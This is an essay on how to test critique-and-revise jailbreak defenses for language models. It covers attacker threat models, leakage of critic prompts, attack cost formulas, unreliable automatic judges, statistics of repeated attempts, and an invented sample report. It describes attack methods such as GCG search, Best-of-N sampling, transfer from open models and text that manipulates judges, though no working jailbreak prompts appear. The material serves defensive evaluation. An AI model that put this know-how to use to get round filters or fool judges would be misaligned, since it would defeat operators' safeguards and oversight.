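In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people have to know a cipher's design for it to stay secret, and an army can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design.

Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine-learning defenses. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system. They see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 re-test of ten detectors to show that some failed even against this attacker, and they later regretted not making that purpose explicit.

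Nasr and colleagues extend the argument to computing power. A cipher can legitimately rely on the fact that breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology could finish. They argue that a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours has no such protection, because an attacker can simply pay for the computing time.

This position is attractive because one result covers many attackers. If a loop withstands someone with full knowledge and ample computation, the operator needn't worry about leaks. But a tester who has every weight may still not know how to use them. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods for text unreliable and computationally demanding. GCG, for example, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. A failed white-box attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than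 for an image classifier.

For jailbreaks, the white-box assumption is also odd if taken literally. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone who can run the model directly doesn't need to beat the filters around it. Likewise, a person with the generator's weights who wants dangerous instructions would run it without the critic. White-box jailbreak tests are still useful as a worst case, because they show what someone with a very good copy of the model might find and then use against the real service. For prompt injection, the assumption can be literally true. The attacker may have the same open-weight model as the victim, but the victim's computer runs the loop and holds the files the attacker wants.

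### Model the attackers who exist

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that most papers on image defenses studied attacks under restrictions that no real attacker faces. These papers rarely give a real-world example, and perhaps the most common one is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. That attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make invisible changes, and found no compelling example. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to, and someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video noticeably because viewers will put up with it.

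"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) calls for researchers to specify what the attacker may submit, who moves first and whether the game repeats. A jailbreaker can submit any text, including gibberish. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may need wording that wouldn't make a human reader suspicious. The order matters because an attacker who commits to a method first gives the defender examples to learn from. An operator who keeps updating the critic has this advantage against people who reuse old jailbreaks.

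Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In one of their case studies, phishing pages got past a commercial detector with decades-old tricks that take little effort. They found no evidence of criminals using gradients, though they acknowledge that such use is almost impossible to rule out. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. Counting only queries would have made its attack look easy, although it may have taken a lot of skilled work.

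*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, since outsiders can neither see their gradients nor freely query them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) compares the cost of a robust model with the likely losses from attacks, and concludes that such attacks are unlikely in most businesses. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that defenders should aim to make an attack cost disproportionately more than the defense, because perfect security is usually unachievable.

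One can write the attacker's cost roughly as

```
cost = N·q + N·b·a + G + h·w
```

where N is the number of queries, q the price of each, b the chance that a query gets the account banned, a the price of a new account, G the cost of computation, and h the hours of work at wage w. With b at 2%, an 800-query search uses up about 16 accounts. That would stop a casual user, but not someone who can buy accounts in bulk. At the same ban rate, a typical successful search by Nasr and colleagues, with a median of 14 to 46 queries depending on the defense, would use up less than one account.

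The cost argument has other weaknesses. Once one person has paid to develop a jailbreak, thousands can copy it. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the computation cost about $1,000 for their 71% result and about $30 for their 33% result, though they spent considerably more while choosing settings. The hours of skilled work required may also be falling, since a small open model adapted the pop-up attacks in the experiment by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues.

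An attacker who never computes a gradient isn't necessarily weak, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers Apruzzese and colleagues by noting that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This takes more attempts than following a gradient but doesn't require the model's weights. Criminals have also had little reason to try anything harder while simple tricks worked. A good critic might stop those tricks and so give criminals a reason to try harder attacks.

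### Report several attackers side by side

Evaluators can also test several attackers and publish all the results, as Carlini and Wagner did with three attackers in 2017. Reš and colleagues define three levels of attacker for their punctuation defense but tested only the lowest. McKenzie and colleagues varied the attackers' access to learn how much their conclusions depended on it.

Comparing the results shows the operator how much it would matter if the critic's prompt leaked, which neither of the other approaches does. If a loop lets through 5% of attacks by people who don't know the prompt and 60% of attacks by people who do, a leak would be a serious incident. If the figures are 5% and 7%, the prompt hardly needs protecting.

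This approach takes more work because a tester has to run a new search for each attacker. It also lets a company put the 5% in its announcement and the 60% in an appendix. And the comparison is misleading if the tester put more effort into one attacker than the other.

### How long secrecy lasts

Whether a secret counts as protection depends mostly on how long it stays secret. The table applies the two conditions from Carlini and colleagues to the parts of a critique-and-revise loop, and its answers are judgments rather than measurements.

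| Part | Easy to replace? | Hard to learn by querying? |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers drawn for each request | Yes | Yes |
| Critic's instructions and gate's threshold | Yes | Doubtful |
| Private weights | No, new ones take training | Mostly, though each verdict reveals a little |
| Open weights | No | Already public |
| Design | No | No |

Prompts leak fairly easily. NIST cites an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for some combinations of model and data. A critic's instructions are probably safer than a chatbot's, because the user doesn't talk to the critic directly, but a critique or revised answer may repeat parts of them. Employees and published papers can reveal them too. An operator can rewrite the instructions within minutes, but the new version may still have the weakness an attacker found in the old one.

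Private weights are harder to steal, but attackers may not need them. NIST warns that attacks developed on open-weight models can transfer to closed ones, and the 33% result is an example. Success rates range from 11.8% for the attacks that Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed on other models to 92.5% for an attacker that Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues trained elsewhere. If the critic is an unmodified open model, anyone can practice on an exact copy. McKenzie and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the filters on private data so that they differ from any model an attacker can practice on. They also suggest not offering the same filters as a separate service.

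Even keeping a defense completely secret may add little protection. The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defense and 95% with one.

A simple model shows how much replacement can help. Suppose a secret leaks at an average rate of λ per month and the operator replaces it every τ months. The expected share of time during which attackers know the current version is

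```
φ = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)
```

With λ = 0.1, or one leak every ten months on average, φ is about 5% if the operator replaces the secret monthly and 42% if yearly. The loop that lets through 5% of attacks before the secret leaks and 60% afterward would have an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 8% with monthly replacement and 28% with yearly replacement. If a design never changes, φ approaches 1 over time. Real leak rates are unknown, and these averages understate the risk from patient attackers, who can wait for a leak before attacking.

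An evaluation should therefore assume that attackers know the defense's design and any open weights, which an operator can't take back. Testing against attackers who don't know private weights or frequently changed prompts is also meaningful, but the result holds only while those stay secret. Reporting results for several attackers works in both situations, which is the best reason to run the extra tests.

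### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers but doesn't require testing against any particular combination of them. It says white-box testing is useful for measuring how a system performs in the worst case and for evaluating mitigations. It calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the normal user interface. NIST also says that people who propose a mitigation should try to break it themselves, and warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find.

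NIST counts some measures the realists favor as mitigations, including bans, identity checks, query limits and less detailed outputs. It notes that several of these can interfere with legitimate use. It deliberately does not say how an organization should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on the evaluation process. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably including the kinds of attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole system or on single components, and from static tests as well as automated attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it.

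AISI separates system safeguards, which act on people who are using the model, from access safeguards, which keep some people out. A critique-and-revise loop is a system safeguard, and an account ban is an access safeguard. If an evaluation mixes them, a low ASR could be due to a good critic or to quick bans. AISI also has a category for measures that keep the other safeguards working over time, which would include replacing a leaked prompt.

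AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses the estimate to work out how much the safeguards discourage misuse. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the attackers in the evaluation are.

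Other researchers also want more attention to complete systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) notes that researchers often study a model alone, when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should prioritize clear product requirements and what real attackers might do.

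### A minimum set for a critique-and-revise loop

None of this guidance specifies which attackers to test against a critique-and-revise loop. The following minimum set is inferred from the guidance and the experiments, and nobody has tested whether it is sufficient.

| | White-box attacker | Gray-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Everything except future random numbers | The design, all the prompts and the gate's threshold | What the operator has made public |
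| Sees | Every draft, critique, score and internal value | Whatever the product shows, and which stage refused | Whatever the product shows |
| Limits | Computing budget only | A large query budget, with no bans | Normal rate limits, monitoring and bans |
| If the attacks fail | Evidence that the protection doesn't depend on secrecy | Evidence that the loop would survive a leak of its prompts | Evidence that the service currently resists outsiders |
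| If they succeed | The loop has a weakness, which outsiders may or may not be able to reach | The loop fails once its prompts leak | The service is vulnerable now |

The white-box attacker should target the whole loop, and only answers that the loop releases should count. A full search takes a lot of compute. If each of GCG's 256,000 queries ran one round of the loop, with a gate check before and after the revision, producing a single string would take 1.28 million model calls. So testers will usually attack the components separately and then try the finished prompts on the complete loop.

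The gray-box attacker is probably the most informative of the three. This attacker can write text for each role, practice on a homemade copy that uses an open model as the critic, and then search on the real system. A few hundred attempts per goal is a reasonable minimum, since Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 in their published search and Limbach and colleagues allowed 512. The tester should also reveal which stage refused each request, unless the operator has shown that attackers can't infer this from the wording or timing of refusals. If the product displays its reasoning or drafts, the attacker should see those too.

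For the black-box attacker, the tester should leave the operator's normal monitoring on and record how many accounts each success used up, what it cost and how long it took. Prompt injection needs a different limit on attempts, because the attacker may have only one chance to fool a particular victim but can first practice on the same assistant with an ordinary account. Allowing only one attempt in total would make the assistant look much safer than it is.

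If each stronger attacker has at least the knowledge, access and budget of the weaker ones, the best possible attacks must satisfy

```
black-box ASR ≤ gray-box ASR ≤ white-box ASR
```

A stronger attacker can have a lower measured success rate than a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion", and it is the same warning sign as in the image-classifier tests. Suppose the gray-box attacker achieves 30 goals out of 100 and the white-box attacker 22, with 15 in common. The white-box attacker could also have used the gray-box prompts, so its rate should be at least 37%. Giving stronger attackers the prompts that worked for weaker ones takes almost no extra work and corrects part of the error, but it can't correct for attacks that nobody thought of.

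An operator who can test against only one of the three attackers should choose the gray-box attacker. A small company that builds its loop on another company's models, for example, has no weights to give a tester, and if it tested only against outsiders, it would not know what happens after a leak.

### When white-box testing is impossible

Outside researchers rarely get the weights of a commercial generator or critic. The company that trained the model can run tests that require the weights itself, or let a trusted outsider run them under a confidentiality agreement. AISI accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see every detail. If the generator and critic come from different companies, each company can test its own model, but someone still has to attack the two models together.

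A partial substitute is to give the attacker more feedback than any user would get. The operator can provide a private interface that returns every draft, critique and score, plus token probabilities if the models provide them, and lets the attacker send text directly to the critic. The *STACK* grid would class this as separable access to black-box components, with some white-box information added. A gradient-free search can use this feedback well. The attacker still can't read the models' internal values, so this kind of test provides little evidence about a gate that relies on them, such as the probe in Anthropic's latest classifiers.

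A tester can also build a replica of the loop from open models, using the same prompts and number of rounds, and attack it with white-box access. If the attack prompts found this way also work on the real loop, it has a weakness. If they don't, the replica's models may be too different from the real ones, so the failure is only weak evidence that the real loop is robust.

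## How to score attacks and report the result

Two teams can test the same critique-and-revise loop against the same attacker and publish very different attack success rates (ASR) because they used different judges, or because one counted attempts and the other counted goals.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The cheapest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every other answer as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared such judges with human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). On average, refusal matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did.

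Many jailbreaks produce answers that sound cooperative and contain nothing useful. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried this and read the full answers, most were vague or incoherent. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate each answer on three questions:

```
score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2
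```

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. An answer that complies, is moderately specific (3 out of 5) and is fully convincing (5 out of 5) scores 0.75. An enthusiastic answer with no content scores 0. The average bias relative to the human ratings was 0.01.

Souly and colleagues also found out why empty answers are so common. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores had to come from the jailbreaks making its answers worse. They also applied the jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. A judge that counts refusals will therefore overrate those jailbreaks.

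Unlike refusal matching, StrongREJECT doesn't penalize a loop for safe and helpful revisions. But a loop could get a low StrongREJECT score by making every answer vague, so the tester also needs to check answers to harmless requests.

Even with a good judge, results can mislead if the list of goals is bad. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so they hardly count as separate goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined another list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy that the list was meant to represent. A critique-and-revise loop that sensibly answers such requests would be scored as unsafe.

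### How far to trust a better judge

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on the same human-labeled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier third with 88.3%. The answers came from the paper that introduced JADES, which may have given it an advantage, but JADES also came first on a second set from the designers of a rival judge.

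Agreement of about 90% is less reassuring when the defense is strong. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one answer per goal, the expected result is

```
measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)
```

JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on the 400 answers. A judge with that rate and a true positive rate of 90% would report a 6.6% failure rate for a loop that actually fails 1% of the time, and most of the reported failures would be false positives.

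The judge's error rates can also differ between the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems actually fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. This could easily happen with a loop, because a reviser may add warnings and caveats that the generator alone would not. A tester should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for the generator and the loop.

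*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automatic judges. People labeled 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts give 22%.) The labelers counted even incorrect instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so their standard was not especially strict. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance.

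The two studies tested different kinds of answers, which helps explain why their results differ. Mu's 400 answers included refusals, which are easy to judge, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that one judge had already flagged. An automated attack selects answers similarly, trying many prompts and keeping the ones the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the more pessimistic study, is therefore a better guide to how many of an automated attack's reported successes are real. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered prompts per request, had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed.

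Adding judges helps less than one might hope. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the others got wrong.

An optimizer may also produce text that manipulates the judge, a weakness Li and colleagues studied with RobustJudge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence about the defense. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

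Randomness in the judge is another source of error. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if the judge flags it several times in a row. When ten flags in a row were required, the success rate of one multi-turn attack was 86% with the judge's randomness setting at zero and 32% with it at one. The rule filters out flags that occur by chance, but it also misses some real successes. A judge that flags a harmful answer 95% of the time would flag it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Setting the randomness to zero makes verdicts repeatable, but wrong verdicts will then usually repeat too.

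A sensible procedure is to have an automatic judge screen the answers and people read those it flags, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also read the highest-scoring answers that it did not flag, since it may have missed some harmful ones. The judge should be a different model from the loop's gate, whereas Kim, Yuk and Cho used the same model for both in their experiment. For technical goals, the readers may need expertise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

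### What repeated attempts do to a small number

A 2% chance per independent attempt becomes 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, over 100 attempts.

A test with no successes needs similar care. Suppose 100 independent attempts all fail. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,   so p ≈ 3%
```

If an attack fails in all n attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, that limit is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. To show with the same confidence that 50 attempts succeed at most 5% of the time, a tester would need about 2,900 failures without a success. Even then, the limit applies only to the attack tested.

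These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. If the loop has no randomness, sending the same prompt 100 times amounts to one trial. Twenty attempts at each of five goals mostly measure how the defense handles those five goals. An attacker who learns from replies can do better than calculated, and one who gets banned will do worse.

Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose one goal in ten has a 20% chance per attempt and the others can't be achieved at all. The average chance is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has achieved 10% of the goals, not 87%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle less extreme cases by assuming that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b.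 The expected share of goals achieved within N attempts is then

```
ASR@N = 1 − Γ(a+b) · Γ(b+N) / ( Γ(b) · Γ(a+b+N) )
```

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a = 0.2 and b = 9.8, the average chance per attempt is again 2%, and the attacker achieves 39% of the goals in 100 attempts.

For large N, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). A tester who has measured the rate at n attempts can therefore forecast it at N:

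```
ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a
```

In the example, a 39% success rate at 100 attempts becomes about 61% at 1,000. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rates of real attacks at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack that does better at one attempt isn't always better later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. The forecast assumes repeated draws from an unchanging attack, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

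Papers sometimes compare success rates that count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% for its new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack could draw 392 answers per goal and keep the best, while GCG got one. With 392 draws, even a 1% chance per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 each harmful question 50 times without a jailbreak, with the model's randomness set very high. This achieved 83% of the goals. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had achieved 88%, under a different judge. Tests of any loop that draws its drafts at random should therefore include plain repetition as an attack.

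An invented test shows how much the counts can differ. Four attackers each make 25 attempts at each of ten goals, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Ana achieves goals 1 to 4, Ben achieves goals 1 and 5, Chloe achieves goal 1, and Dev achieves none.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Goals achieved by an average attacker | 1.75 of 10 (17.5%) |
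| Goals achieved by anyone | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Attackers who achieved at least one goal | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Attackers who achieved every goal | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The 50% figure suits an operator worried that people will share jailbreaks, and the 17.5% figure suits one worried about attackers working alone. The 3% figure is little help in judging either risk unless the reader also knows how many attempts an attacker can make.

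### The 2019 checklist, adapted to loops

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in testing image defenses. They call it "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could pass every item, and one of the strongest defenses known at the time did not pass them all. Much of the checklist applies to critique-and-revise loops with small changes.

| Advice for image defenses | Version for a loop |
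|---|---|
| Make a claim that an experiment could contradict | State the goals, attacker, query budget, judge and highest success rate claimed |
| Attack a similar model without the defense | Attack the generator alone, and the loop with its critic removed |
| Plot success against the size of the change to the image | Plot success against queries, with a separate curve for each limit on rounds |
| Double the attack's steps and see whether it does better | Double the query budget |
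| Count success per image, over all attacks | Count a goal as achieved if any attack achieved it |
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | Report over-refusal and the quality of answers to harmless requests |
| Describe every attack and its settings | Include the attacks that failed |
| Release code and trained models | Also release the prompts, the gate's threshold, model versions and test dates |

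The claim "an attacker who knows the prompts achieves fewer than 40% of these 200 goals with 500 queries each" is specific enough to refute, so a test that fails to refute it gives some evidence for it. "Our loop is robust to jailbreaks" is too vague to test in this way.

Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. If the reviser does just as well without a critique, the critic adds computation without improving the result. If refusing every flagged draft is just as safe as revising it, the revision step is worth keeping only if it helps ordinary users. A comparison with the generator alone should also give both systems the same total computation, in line with the recommendations of Croce and colleagues, perhaps by letting the generator reason for longer.

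A failed attack is informative only if it could have worked. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a deliberately weak defense first. In a critique-and-revise loop, the tester can tell the critic and the gate to approve everything. If the attack still fails, it may be unable to get a harmful draft from the generator, and its failure is not evidence that the critic works.

For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on ordinary inputs. A loop's designers can similarly plot ASR against over-refusal by repeating the test at several thresholds. They should also ask people to compare the loop's answers to harmless requests with the generator's.

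Model versions and dates matter because, as Rando and colleagues note, companies often update their models without announcing it. Someone who repeats the test a month later may be attacking a different system.

### A sample report

The following report is invented, including the loop and all the numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker with the knowledge and budget below achieves fewer than 40% of 200 harmful goals |
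| System | One commercial model as generator, critic and reviser, a separate gate, up to two rounds, refusal as the fallback |
| Attacker | Knows the design, prompts and threshold; sees released answers and which stage refused; has 500 queries per goal and no risk of a ban |
| Attacks | Automated search achieved 49 goals; prompts that two testers wrote for the critic and reviser achieved 17; strings optimized on an open replica achieved none; together, 58 |
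| Judge | The automatic judge flagged answers for 81 goals, and two readers confirmed 54; they read the five highest-scoring answers for each other goal and found 4 more |
| Point of failure | The gate passed a harmful draft for 35 goals and a harmful revision for 23 |
| Success by query budget | 5% with 10 queries, 16% with 100, 29% with 500, 34% with 1,000 |
| Success by round limit, 500 queries | 33% with one round, 29% with two, 30% with four |
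| Answer quality | On 300 ordinary requests, raters preferred the generator's answer 41% of the time and the loop's 33% |
| Not tested | Gradient attacks on the real models, long conversations, languages other than English |
| Released | Code, prompts, threshold, model versions and test dates |

The testers ran the attacks afresh on each version of the system and measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

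| Version | Goals achieved | Over-refusal | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 164 of 200 (82%) | 4% | 1.0 |
| Generator with longer reasoning | 150 of 200 (75%) | 5% | 3.4 |
| Gate that refuses flagged drafts | 62 of 200 (31%) | 15% | 2.0 |
| Loop without a critique | 70 of 200 (35%) | 8% | 2.7 |
| Full loop | 58 of 200 (29%) | 7% | 3.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the full loop is 23% to 36%, so this test did not refute the claim. The full loop and the simple gate differ by only four goals, which could be chance. The loop also refused about half as many harmless requests, which is probably the better argument for using it.

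Suppose the designers had also tried one published jailbreak on each goal, and three had worked. They might have written:

> Our critique-and-revise loop stops 98.5% of jailbreaks and makes the model robust to attack.

The evidence supports a less exciting statement:

> An attacker who knew the loop's prompts and made 500 queries per goal achieved 29% of 200 harmful goals, compared with 82% against the generator alone. The rate was still rising at 1,000 queries. The loop refused 7% of borderline harmless requests, compared with 4% for the generator alone. A gate that refused flagged drafts was about equally safe but refused 15% of those requests.

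### The cost of testing

A small team may not have the resources to do all this. Each query to a critique-and-revise loop triggers several model calls, the sample report needs five versions of the system, and few teams can recruit hundreds of human attackers.

Some of this work takes less time and money than it sounds. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on their 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Their human ratings cost $2,500, or under $2 per answer, with five ratings for each. For attacks that amount to repeated sampling, Feng and colleagues' method can replace 1,000 attempts per goal with 100. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

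Searching for new attacks still takes the most resources, especially when the attacker learns from each reply. A team that lacks those resources can still publish its design and its results against static attacks, as long as it claims only that those attacks failed. Releasing working code makes it easier for others to continue the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues report that when some of them re-tested the image defenses of 2018, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them.

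### Whether to publish the attacks

The other objection is that a detailed report helps people misuse the system. This is partly valid for working prompts. In the replay experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li, saved attacks worked again on the same model about two thirds of the time, so a published prompt could be useful to people who couldn't have written it.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack algorithm, but argue that keeping it secret would be more dangerous, because operators would go on trusting defenses that don't work. This is a good argument for publishing methods, budgets and success rates, but a weaker one for publishing prompts that still work against a live service, since most readers can assess the evidence without them. A reasonable compromise is to give such prompts to the operator and to trusted researchers first, and publish them once they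 stop working.

The choice of goals can also reduce the risk. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would reveal little new. Such questions can show whether a loop's protection fails, but not how much a successful attacker would gain from a model that knows more than a web search would find.
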